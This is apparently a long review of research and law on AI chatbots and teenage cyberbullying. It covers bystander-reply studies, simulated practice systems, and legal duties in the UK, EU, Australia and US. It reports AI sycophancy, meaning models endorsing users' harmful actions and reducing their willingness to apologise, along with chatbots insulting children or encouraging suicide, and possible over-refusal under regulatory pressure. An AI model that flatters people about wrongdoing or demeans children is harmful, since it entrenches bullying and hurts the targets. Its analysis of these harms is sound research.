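Instructions based on psychological research do not guarantee better drafts. In *Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of reply to 996 real aggressive messages from social media:

- a fixed reminder, taken from Reddit, that the site does not tolerate harassment
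- a reply from GPT-4o, which the researchers simply asked to write a bystander's response
- a reply from AllyGPT, which is the same model with detailed instructions.

AllyGPT first classifies a message by how uncivil it is and whether it attacks a group or an individual. It then selects one or more of five strategies: calling out the behaviour, correcting false claims, comforting the target, advising the target to leave the conversation, or changing the subject. Three graduate students in psychology rated the replies from 1 to 5.

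| Average rating | Fixed reminder | Plain GPT-4o | AllyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users would like the reply | 3.50 | 4.14 | 3.98 |
| It would improve the discussion | 3.81 | 4.16 | 3.89 |
| It would change the aggressor's behaviour | 3.06 | 3.83 | 3.45 |

Overall, plain GPT-4o scored highest on all three measures. AllyGPT scored higher on two of them for the mildest messages, but there were only 46 of those. In interviews, the raters described plain GPT-4o's replies as natural and AllyGPT's as sometimes too direct.

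These ratings are predictions by three trained adults, and each reply was rated by only one of them. No bystander used the replies and no aggressor read them, so the study did not measure behaviour or intentions. Three-quarters of the messages attacked groups, often with racist jokes. Attacks on individuals are closer to bullying, and replies to them got lower ratings on every measure.

Some of the advice would also work poorly in a school. One AllyGPT reply suggests that the target step away from the conversation for a while, which makes sense for an adult arguing with strangers. But if Omar leaves the class group chat, he misses homework reminders and weekend plans, and Lena succeeds in driving him out.

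The replies were also too long. The plain ones averaged 66 words and AllyGPT's 47, whereas Lu and colleagues set a range of about 3 to 13 words when they wanted replies that resembled real adolescents' messages. In a teenagers' group chat, a 66-word comment about respect would look like an announcement from the head teacher, and pupils would probably resent it or laugh at it.

### Practising on simulated classmates

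Practice could help with several of the five steps at once, without hurting anyone if it goes badly. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, built a simulated social network where language models play the bullies, the victims and the other bystanders. The researchers made three versions in turn, designing each new one to address what had stopped people in the one before. Thirty-four adults aged 18 to 34 each tried one version.

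Six people used the first version, an ordinary feed. They scrolled past cruel posts but recognised them easily when the researchers later asked them to slow down. The second version showed one incident at a time and highlighted the bullying in red. All eight users noticed it, but only one posted a public objection. The third version, with 20 users, added a checklist of suggested actions, including posting something publicly.

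Yang and colleagues conclude that people had to shift their attention three times before they spoke up. They had to look properly at the incident, then turn from themselves to the bully and victim, and finally think of everyone else who would read the exchange. Many participants saw the bullying as a private conflict, and one thought of arranging a meeting between the bully and victim. Others came to see a public comment as a way to show the audience that the behaviour was unacceptable. Everyone who made all three shifts then spoke up in public, without being taught what to say.

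This seems to contradict the EmojiGen experiment, in which help with wording made a big difference. Both results could be right, because EmojiGen put a button beside every comment, which may have helped with attention as well as wording by reminding people that they could respond.

Posting in the simulation was a form of behaviour, but there was no control group, and the checklist had told participants to post. When the researchers removed the checklist for a second set of incidents, some participants stopped commenting publicly. One agreed that a public comment was the best approach but said, "It's just not something I do." Private habits lasted better, and several participants kept messaging victims and asking bullies about their motives. For a teenager who fears Lena, messaging Omar privately may be more useful than commenting publicly.

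Yang and colleagues point out that whatever stops people from intervening in a harmless simulation would probably stop them even more often in real life, but help that works in the simulation may not work outside it. The study is therefore better evidence about what holds bystanders back than about how to train them.

A simulation can also teach the wrong lesson. In one scenario, the bully deletes an embarrassing photograph only if the user explains the harm and accepts that the bully didn't intend it. This is a sensible way to talk to a thoughtless friend, but a pupil who learns to respond this way every time will be badly prepared for someone who posted the photograph to cause hurt.

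Teenagers may need help with earlier steps than adults do. Zou and colleagues interviewed ten children and teenagers aged 9 to 14 and seven educators about why young people don't defend others, and identified three barriers: not knowing what to say or what would happen next, fear of confrontation and retaliation, and a lack of empathy. Five of the young people and five of the educators then tried a prototype chatbot with scripted replies, built into a simulated social media feed. They preferred a friendly, encouraging tone and specific language that made them think. Designers can use these findings, but the study can't show that such a chatbot works because it had no comparison group and measured neither behaviour nor intentions.

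*A Piece of Theatre*, which studied how teachers would design these chatbots, gives an example of the style. A simulated bully makes fun of a pupil called Alex under Alex's post about a ballet recital. The pupil who is practising tells the bully to shut up, and the chatbot asks whether attacking the bully is the best way to handle the situation. A short question like this is less likely to annoy a teenager than a paragraph about kindness.

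Lilo is the only one of these practice systems that both uses modern language models and has been tested with children. A child joins a WhatsApp-style chat in which Sagi refuses to invite his friend Reut to his "boys only" birthday party. A mentor, also called Lilo, interrupts with red, yellow or green messages, which mean stop, think about the other side, or carry on. If the child types something abusive, the system shows the message on a red background and doesn't send it to Sagi or Reut.

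Elbaum and colleagues tested it with 28 children aged 9 to 11 in Israel, in sessions with about 18 minutes of chatting. They got usable survey answers from 26.

| Average answer (1–7) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I could cope if someone were unpleasant to me | 4.85 | 5.77 |
| I could respond if someone were unpleasant to another child | 4.58 | 5.38 |

Both increases were statistically significant, but the children's answers about what they would do in response to unpleasant behaviour hardly changed. The study had no control group and measured only confidence and intentions. An experimenter also read the confidence questions aloud, so some children may have given the answers they thought would please.

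The design may also have boosted the children's confidence, because Sagi becomes more willing to compromise after a child sends two or three constructive messages in a row. A single boys-only party is also not bullying, as one child recognised in saying that people can decide for themselves what to do on their birthday. Several children asked for harder stories, including one about everyone ganging up on somebody.

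Most of the children liked the mentor, and the children's average rating of their wish to have Lilo available was 6.5 out of 7. Some found it annoying to be told what to pay attention to after writing a message. These responses are the only direct evidence here on whether children resent being lectured by a machine, and they are fairly reassuring, although fourteen-year-olds may be less patient.

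A randomised study cited by Elbaum and colleagues gives stronger evidence that practice helps. Adults who practised with a system called Rehearsal used more cooperative strategies in an actual conflict than a control group given teaching materials. A similar study with teenagers could count how often they defend a classmate in the weeks after practising.

### The private chat

In the experiments described so far, the AI could see the bullying, but in a private chat it has only the user's account. For example, Lena might write that Omar has been "so dramatic" since she played a little joke on him, and ask whether she did anything wrong.

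Chatbots are inclined to tell her that she didn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 models with people's judgements. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers used three sets of material:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, where people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher
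- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The readers had blamed the author of every post in the set, but the models sided with the author in 51% of cases
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, which the models endorsed 47% of the time.

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided any bins.

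The companies have since replaced many of these models, so the percentages may not describe current ones. The effect of such replies on people is less likely to go out of date. Cheng and colleagues measured this effect in three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. Each participant received either approving replies or replies that could include disagreement.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, with approving replies | Willingness to make amends |
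|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict from their own past | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants only stated their intentions, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about half a point on the rating scale. That is still notable after one short conversation, and a teenager may have many such conversations.

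An approving chatbot resembles a reinforcer, the pupil who laughs when Lena imitates Omar. Both give her a reason to think that what she did was fine, and neither needs to hurt Omar directly. A reinforcer's laughter also raises her standing in the class, which a private chat can't do. But the chatbot's approval may be a more convincing justification because it seems to come from outside the quarrel, while a classmate who laughs is obviously on Lena's side. In one of the experiments, approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

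Two easy remedies, telling people that the reply came from an AI and replacing a warm tone with a neutral one, made no significant difference. The result for tone suggests that a chatbot can stay friendly with Lena as long as it doesn't approve of what she did. Companies may be reluctant to make chatbots less approving, since participants trusted the approving replies more and preferred them. The stakes are high for children's apps, because KORA found that resisting flattery was the best predictor of safety.

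The experiments don't isolate users who were in the right, as a victim of bullying would be. In the two with imagined conflicts, Reddit users had already judged that the participant's character was in the wrong. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, and for them less willingness to apologise could be a good result. If Omar asked a chatbot whether he had provoked Lena and should say sorry, and the model had learned to challenge every user, its answer would favour Lena, who is bullying him.

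There was also no comparison group without advice, so the difference between the groups may arise partly because the disagreeing replies made people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. If so, a chatbot that disagrees well could help, as a defender might.

The chatbot can sympathise with the feeling straight away, but it should ask about the facts before judging anyone, as it should when asked for a cruel message. In Lena's case, it would help to ask, "What did he do when you played the joke?" If she says he left the room, the chatbot has a reason to tell her that it wasn't a joke to him.

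### Helping a victim reply

Lu and colleagues also tested whether AI could help someone who was being harassed. One model read the conversation and chose one of seven strategies, such as warning the harasser of consequences, appealing to empathy or pointing out hypocrisy. A second step then used that strategy to write one or two short messages in a teenager's style.

Three young adults compared the AI's messages with the adolescents' real replies in 100 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged the AI's messages more helpful in 80% of cases, based on whether they would stop the harassment, calm things down, strengthen the user's position and give emotional support. However, they thought the AI sounded more natural in only about 6%. If Lena realised that software had written Omar's answer, she could mock him for that too.

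The choice of cases is another reason to treat the 80% with caution. People had identified only 41 harassing messages, so at least 59 of the 100 cases must have come from the detector. If it was as unreliable there as in the test, roughly half of the 100 cases weren't harassment. A calm, supportive answer may easily look better than a teenager's joke when evaluators believe they are reading about abuse.

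Nobody sent any of the AI's messages, so the study did not measure harassers' behaviour or victims' wellbeing. The evaluators started with quite different opinions and reached near-complete agreement only after four meetings. They seldom thought ignoring the harasser would have been better, but the research that Lu and colleagues review is mixed. Ignoring a harasser sometimes works and sometimes backfires, and confronting one can restore a victim's sense of control but may also escalate the conflict.

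Omar needs a good answer to Lena, but he may also want to know whether to block her, keep screenshots or talk to a teacher. There is very little research on how well chatbots advise teenagers about such choices. KIDBench, described earlier, scores replies to questions about bullying, but it covers children aged 7 to 11 and can't show whether the advice worked.

### Telling an adult

None of the experiments described here tested what happens when software alerts a parent or teacher whenever it detects bullying, as some people would want. Few bullied children turn to a chatbot, but for those who do and have told nobody else, an alert might be the only way for an adult to find out. If the detector in the Instagram study had sent its alerts to parents, they would have received 109 about harmless messages and 24 about real harassment, and each would have exposed part of a private conversation.

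Children may also stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them. Several children who tried Lilo said they felt free to experiment because nobody would hold their words against them, whereas classmates in a real group chat do. They were describing practice, and a child who confides a real secret has more to lose if the chatbot reports it.

A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to ask Omar which adult he trusts and help him write to that person, and to alert someone without his permission only if he seems to be in serious danger. It should explain this rule before he confides anything. The drawback is that Omar may never agree to involve an adult, and the bullying may go on for months while the only record of it is in the chatbot.

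Schools could test the compromise against automatic alerts by giving each version to a different group of pupils and telling them how it works. Researchers would need to count how many pupils mentioned being bullied, how many of those an adult then helped, and whether the bullying stopped. Automatic alerts might get help to a larger share of the pupils who confided in the chatbot but still help fewer pupils overall, if most pupils stopped confiding in it.

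## Legal duties to design chatbots for children

Parents and teachers seldom see what a chatbot writes to a child, but governments can regulate the company that runs it. Several now impose a design duty, a legal obligation to build or run a service so that it suits the age of the children who use it. Three questions show what such a law does about bullying:

1. Does it protect a child whom the chatbot insults?
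2. Does it require the chatbot not to help a child harass someone?
3. Does it protect the targeted child, who may never have used the chatbot?

No law described here clearly does all three. The newest chatbot laws mostly concern suicide, sex and dependence. The laws that most help a targeted child deal with intimate images, or with posts that somebody has already published.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

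The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) lists "bullying content" as one kind of content that is harmful to children. Content can qualify if it targets a person and either conveys a serious threat, is humiliating or degrading, or forms part of a campaign of mistreatment. A single humiliating post can therefore count, even without the intent, repetition or imbalance of power that researchers usually require to call something bullying.

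The Act's child safety duties took effect in July 2025. In *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, Griffiths (2026) reminded companies that a service children are likely to use must assess the risks to them, then either follow the codes of practice from Ofcom, the regulator, or protect children equally well in some other way. Platforms must prevent children of any age from encountering content that encourages suicide, but for bullying they need only protect the age groups they judge to be at risk.

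Whether a chatbot has these duties depends on how it works, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains.

| What the chatbot does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Lets users share content with one another | Covered, like social media |
| Searches several websites or databases to answer | Covered, like a search engine |
| Can generate pornography | Must use highly effective age checks |
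| None of these | Not covered |

Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 adds that when users create and share characters, whatever those characters write counts as user-generated content. If another user's character tells a boy that he is disgusting, the reply could be bullying content, which the platform would have to protect him from. The Act doesn't apply if the same words come from a private chatbot with no search function. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a policy paper from the UK's technology department (DSIT), states that the Act already covers the majority of the chatbots children use most.

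The Act fits Lena's request for a post insulting Omar less well, because the child safety duties concern what children encounter on a service. If a covered chatbot writes the post, Lena is the child who encounters it there, so the law, read literally, protects her and not Omar. Omar benefits only if the company responds by making the chatbot refuse such requests. Once Lena puts the post in the class group chat, the messaging service has duties towards Omar, but only because he uses it.

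### What changed in the UK in 2026

The legal gap for standalone chatbots became obvious in January, when people used the Grok chatbot to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X, the social network where the pictures were circulating. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the UK's digital and culture department (DCMS).

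The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, has since given ministers the power to close part of the gap. While the bill was still in Parliament, two ministers explained the power to the House of Lords in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). They wrote that the government could bring the remaining AI services under the Online Safety Act and make them reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of people using AI to commit "priority offences", which are crimes listed in that Act.

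Ministers haven't used the power yet. A consultation on how to use it opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

The new rules would not cover most insults from chatbots, because calling a boy ugly, for example, is not usually a crime. They could do more about Lena's behaviour. In England and Wales, harassment generally requires at least two incidents, so her school term of mocking posts might qualify. Because harassment is a priority offence, regulations could require providers of standalone chatbots to reduce the risk that people use them to harass someone, which would protect Omar whether or not he had an account. The government's announcement gives child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of suicide as examples but doesn't mention harassment, so bullying researchers have a good reason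 to respond to the consultation.

A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her gets stronger protection. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes new offences of making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images or images of child sexual abuse, and a duty on platforms and search services to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. The offences could prevent images from being made because they apply to the tools. The takedown duty can only shorten the time an image stays online, and a whole school could still see it within two days.

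The government also has plans under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, a second Act from April. DSIT intends to make chatbots introduce regular breaks for under-18s, to keep under-18s away from sexualised chatbots and, from spring 2027, to ban social media companies from serving under-16s. A compulsory break would interrupt a companion chatbot that belittles a child, but the chatbot could continue afterwards. The social media ban would probably not cover class group chats because, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), the government does not intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp.

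### The UK children's code

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has a children's code that covers most online services children are likely to use, including standalone chatbots. Companies have had to follow it since September 2021. Under one of its 15 standards, they should not use children's personal data in ways known to harm their wellbeing. If a companion chatbot stored the fact that a boy had no friends and used it to belittle him, the company might be breaching the code, though this would be a novel use of it.

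The code covers children who use the service, so it does little to stop Lena. Broader data protection law gives Omar rights over information about himself, even if he has never opened the app. He could ask the company to erase what Lena typed about his stammer, but he would first have to find out that she had typed it.

### European Union

The EU regulates online platforms and AI systems in separate laws, and a chatbot that takes part in bullying can fall between them.

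Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. Under the guidelines, platforms should let minors block or mute any user, prevent anyone from adding a minor to a group without consent, and avoid switching on built-in AI chatbots for minors automatically. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28.

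These measures would help Omar on a social network, but less in a private group chat or against a standalone chatbot, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public.

The AI Act covers chatbots directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, with the aim or effect of distorting their behaviour, if significant harm is likely. A companion chatbot that made a lonely child feel worthless so that he kept talking to it might meet that test, though rudeness alone would not. A regulator would have to show both the change in the child's behaviour and the harm.

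Since August 2026 the AI Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The experiments with computerised ball games suggest that exclusion and insults still hurt when people know this. The Act also requires deepfakes to be labelled, but it exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a pupil who makes a deepfake to bully a classmate.

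In February 2026 the European Commission published an action plan against cyberbullying. Its main proposal is an app through which bullied children anywhere in the EU could report what happened and get help. Children could use the app even if they had never used the chatbot involved in the bullying. The plan is a policy document and gives chatbot companies no new duties.

### Australia

Australia comes closest to protecting the targeted child directly. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, a bullied child, or a parent acting for the child, can complain about material likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate that child. If the service doesn't remove the material within 48 hours of a complaint, the eSafety Commissioner can order its removal, normally within 24 hours. The Commissioner can also order the person who posted it to take it down, stop posting such material or apologise.

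The scheme applies whether Lena wrote the post herself or had a chatbot write it, and Omar doesn't need an account on the service where it appeared. But it applies only once there is something to remove, so it doesn't require a chatbot to refuse to write the post.

The scheme is also poorly suited to a chatbot's own insults. For it to apply, an ordinary reasonable person must conclude that the material was probably intended to have an effect on a particular child. This test again depends on intent, which a chatbot may not have. Even if the complaint succeeded, deleting one message from a private conversation would not stop the chatbot from writing another.

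Industry codes deal with companion chatbots more directly. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Are 'Clear Danger' to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025) reported that eSafety announced the rules in September 2025. Since March 2026, the codes have required companies to keep children away from sexual content and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, using age checks where a chatbot can produce such content. The companion that urged a suicidal boy in Victoria to kill himself would now break these rules, though the companions that called him ugly might not.

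The best-known Australian law sets a minimum age for social media and took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Brown reports in *Social media ban to help target teen bullying rates* that Jason Clare, the education minister, said the law would also remove children's access to chatbots on social media sites. Even if it does, a 14-year-old can still open a standalone chatbot, because the law covers only services whose significant purpose is to let people interact with one another.

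### Chatbot laws in American states

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Operators must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot isn't human, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content. The law doesn't mention insults or the harassment of other people. Someone injured by a violation can sue, but they would have to connect their injury to one of the law's duties.

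Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to JCOTS, they added exemptions for smart speakers and video games at the industry's request, and many advocacy groups withdrew their support.

Several other states have used California's law as a model. By the end of July 2026, governors had signed 16 chatbot laws that year, ten of them with specific provisions for minors. One reason for the focus on children is a White House order that discouraged states from burdening AI companies but made an exception for child safety. According to JCOTS, most of the states' proposals draw on the same set of provisions:

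- regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human
- a protocol for users in crisis, with a referral to a helpline
- a ban on posing as a licensed medical professional
- annual reports on safety and incidents
- for minors, limits on sexual content, unpredictable rewards and manipulative design.

The limits on manipulative design could help a child whose companion chatbot insults him to keep him talking. They would probably not cover a companion that is nasty without that aim, and none of the listed duties requires a chatbot to refuse Lena. The reporting rules may be more useful than they look if companies have to count abusive replies as incidents, because researchers have no such figures now.

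State attorneys general enforce most of these laws. JCOTS warns that their offices often lack staff, and that no technical agency exists to define phrases such as "reasonable efforts". Some laws contain so many exemptions that they may not cover mainstream chatbots.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. One bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from AI companions and prohibit chatbots that encourage minors to commit violence. It is unusual in addressing harm that a child might do to someone else, but the violence provision would not cover nonviolent bullying, such as a cruel poem. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers.

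### Intimate deepfakes and lawsuits in the United States

The Take It Down Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, already protects people shown in fake nudes. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. When the picture shows a minor, the offence covers anyone who publishes it to humiliate, harass or degrade that child, a description that fits bullying well. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Under this rule, the girls in the Louisiana case could have requested removal without an account on the platform.

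However, the Act concerns publication. It doesn't punish a pupil who makes a picture and keeps it, and it places no duties on the company whose tool made the picture. It also doesn't cover text, so Omar could not use it against a song about his stammer.

States have also sued chatbot companies under older laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used addictive design to hook minors. Florida sued OpenAI in June over unfair and deceptive trade practices, and eight more states followed in October. "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reported allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

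The allegations about violence concern other people as well as users, so these suits could encourage companies to consider third parties. However, none of the suits, as reported, is about bullying, and this kind of suit would be awkward for Omar to use because consumer law is mainly about what a company promised its users.

### Dates, enforcers and penalties

| Law or code | In force since | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
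|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, child safety duties | July 2025 | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| UK children's code | September 2021 | Information Commissioner's Office | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, under data protection law |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | February 2024 | European Commission and national regulators | 6% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | February 2025 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
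| Australian cyberbullying scheme | January 2022 | eSafety | More than A$800,000 for a company that ignores a removal notice |
| Australian codes for companion chatbots | March 2026 | eSafety | A$49.5 million |
| Australian minimum age for social media | December 2025 | eSafety | A$49.5 million |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Injured people, through the courts | No cap; damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
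| US Take It Down Act | May 2025 (removal duty May 2026) | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | Three years in prison if the victim is a minor; civil fines for platforms |

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher of the two applies to large companies. These fines are big enough to worry any large company, but the maximum gives little indication of how likely a company is to pay it. Ofcom has opened an investigation of Novi, a companion chatbot service with between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK, over age checks for pornography, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. The investigation would help a child insulted by one of Novi's characters only if the checks kept that child off the service altogether.

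### Age checks and privacy

A company can't give a child special protection if it mistakes the child for an adult, as happened in the tests of ChatGPT's teen mode. Supporters of age checks can fairly argue that without them, a legal duty to design chatbots for children protects mainly those who gave their real age when they signed up.

A service that has to identify children must check the ages of adults too, which can mean collecting identity documents, face scans or records of behaviour. JCOTS points out that a badly drafted law may lead companies to collect more data about minors, the people it is supposed to protect. The privacy risk is greater for chatbots than for video sites, because a leak could connect a user's real name with their private conversations.

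*June progress statement* (Kendall, 2026), the British technology secretary's letter to Ofcom, asks the regulator to avoid age checks that exclude people who are old enough but have no passport or driving licence. For social media, the British government expects that many adults won't need a new check, for instance because their account has been open for more than 16 years. That exemption wouldn't help chatbot users for many years, since ChatGPT launched only in 2022.

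DSIT cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check. The most common methods were a fake birthdate, used by 13% of those aged 9 to 16, and somebody else's account, used by 9%. These figures strengthen the case for better checks more than they weaken it, because almost any check that verifies age would catch a fake birthdate. Borrowed accounts are harder to deal with. If an older brother proves he is an adult and then lends his phone to his younger sister, the chatbot will treat her as an adult with more confidence than if his age had never been verified.

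The British government decided not to put age limits on VPNs, which hide a user's location. It had heard that limits could push children towards riskier services and harm vulnerable groups, such as LGBT+ young people and those living with domestic abuse. It also cited polling in which children who used VPNs did so mostly to protect their privacy.

For bullying, age checks matter less than this argument suggests. A chatbot doesn't need to know Lena's age to refuse to help her humiliate Omar, since it shouldn't help a 30-year-old humiliate a 14-year-old either. Age matters more when a product is acceptable for adults but not for children, such as a companion that insults its user on request. For intimate features, JCOTS sensibly suggests giving everyone a restricted version by default and requiring an account only for people who want a less restricted one. The same arrangement could work for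 cruel characters, and companies would then have to check far fewer people's ages.

### Free expression

A company may be fined for letting a cruel post through but not for refusing a harmless request, so its safest course is to refuse too much. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, lists "baked-in over-removal" of users' content among critics' complaints about the British law, along with harm to small, low-risk forums. A chatbot under the same pressure might refuse to write Priya's affectionate birthday roast or a short story with a bully in it. It might also refuse to suggest something Omar could say back to Lena, which would hurt the child the law was meant to help.

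Defenders of regulation can reply that a chatbot's refusal to write a post does not silence anyone. Lena can still write it herself, and the law that applies to her own words stays the same. This is a good answer for refusals, but it works less well for removing a post that a person has written.

In the United States the dispute is constitutional. JCOTS reports a continuing debate about whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. It adds that users may have a right to receive that output even if the chatbot has no right to speak. Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims over Sewell Setzer's death to proceed, writing only that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage of the case. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, overstates the ruling by describing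 it as a finding that chatbot output is not protected speech. Because the families settled with Character.AI, no higher court will review the question in that case.

To avoid the problem, JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content. It suggests, among other things, a default model with limited sycophancy, which could matter more for bullying than anything in the laws states have passed. A chatbot that flatters less is less likely to tell Lena that Omar deserved it. But design is hard to separate from content here, because a rule against excessive agreement also limits what the chatbot may say. A narrow duty not to help humiliate a real, identifiable child would probably be easier to defend than a general duty to be less agreeable, and easier for companies to follow.

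### Alerts to parents

Parents can do things a regulator can't, such as talking to the school the same day, and they may be the only people who can learn that a chatbot is insulting their child. DCMS says that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, so both parents and regulators have trouble seeing the harm. In the British consultation, 84% of those who answered the full questionnaire agreed that parents should have control over their children's online experiences. Among children who responded, 55% agreed that parents should have control over which services they could use. People chose whether to respond, so neither figure reliably measures public opinion.

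Parents can set a time limit on an app without reading their child's conversations, but an alert about a conversation reveals what the child confided. Some children have good reason to keep that from a parent. For a boy whose classmates torment him for being gay and whose father would throw him out for it, an alert about the bullying could do more harm than the bullying.

The British children's code allows parental monitoring but expects the service to give the child an obvious sign that it is happening. JCOTS would have services turn on strict settings for minors by default and let parents loosen them. JCOTS does not list alerts to parents among the common provisions of the state laws. Legislators would be wise to wait for trials like those described in the previous section before requiring such alerts.

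### Banning children or redesigning the product

Supporters of a ban can point to the UK, which has instead required services to protect children by design since July 2025. Nine months later, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content, according to the chair of a House of Lords committee in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). A ban is also simpler to explain and to check, because a regulator can count underage accounts but has to read conversations to judge whether a chatbot is kind.

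Opponents answer that a ban leaves the product unchanged for every child who still gets access. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, warns that blanket bans risk "creating the illusion of safety" while unsafe design goes uncorrected. Lorraine Finlay, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, argued in LSJ in 2025 against banning chatbots and for a legal duty on AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a duty resembles the reasonable-person test from bullying research. Depending on its wording, it could also protect people who don't use the product, since companies can easily foresee that pupils will ask a chatbot to mock a classmate.

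Exposure to harmful content in the UK may have stayed the same because design duties don't work or because nobody has enforced them hard enough, and the evidence so far doesn't settle which. Smith reports that some supporters of the Act call its enforcement a paper tiger, and that Ofcom replies that it must consult widely and respect human rights law before it acts. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects the law to be fully implemented only by mid-2027. In Australia, eSafety announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts under the minimum age law, but that figure doesn't show how many children opened new accounts or whether anyone was bullied less.

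A ban is particularly weak against bullying because it protects excluded children from the chatbot but not from the people who can still use it. If a law kept everyone under 16 off chatbots, a 17-year-old could still ask for a poem about Omar. For most bullying, redesign is the better first step. A ban makes more sense for companions whose whole appeal is intimacy or cruelty, because little would be left after a redesign.

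Legislators could also give people who don't use a chatbot a way to complain about it. If Omar found out that someone had made an imitation of him on a companion app, he could ask the company to delete it and to stop anyone from making another. Australia already has a similar scheme for published posts, as do the UK and the United States for intimate images. Extending this to private characters would be harder, since the victim may never hear of them, but it wouldn't require anyone to prove their age.

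Better evidence on bans may come from the UK, where the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, will fund studies of the social media ban involving tens of thousands of teenagers. DSIT describes these as mental health studies. If the researchers also asked about bullying and chatbots before the ban begins in spring 2027, they could find out whether the ban reduces bullying or moves it to services that children can still use.
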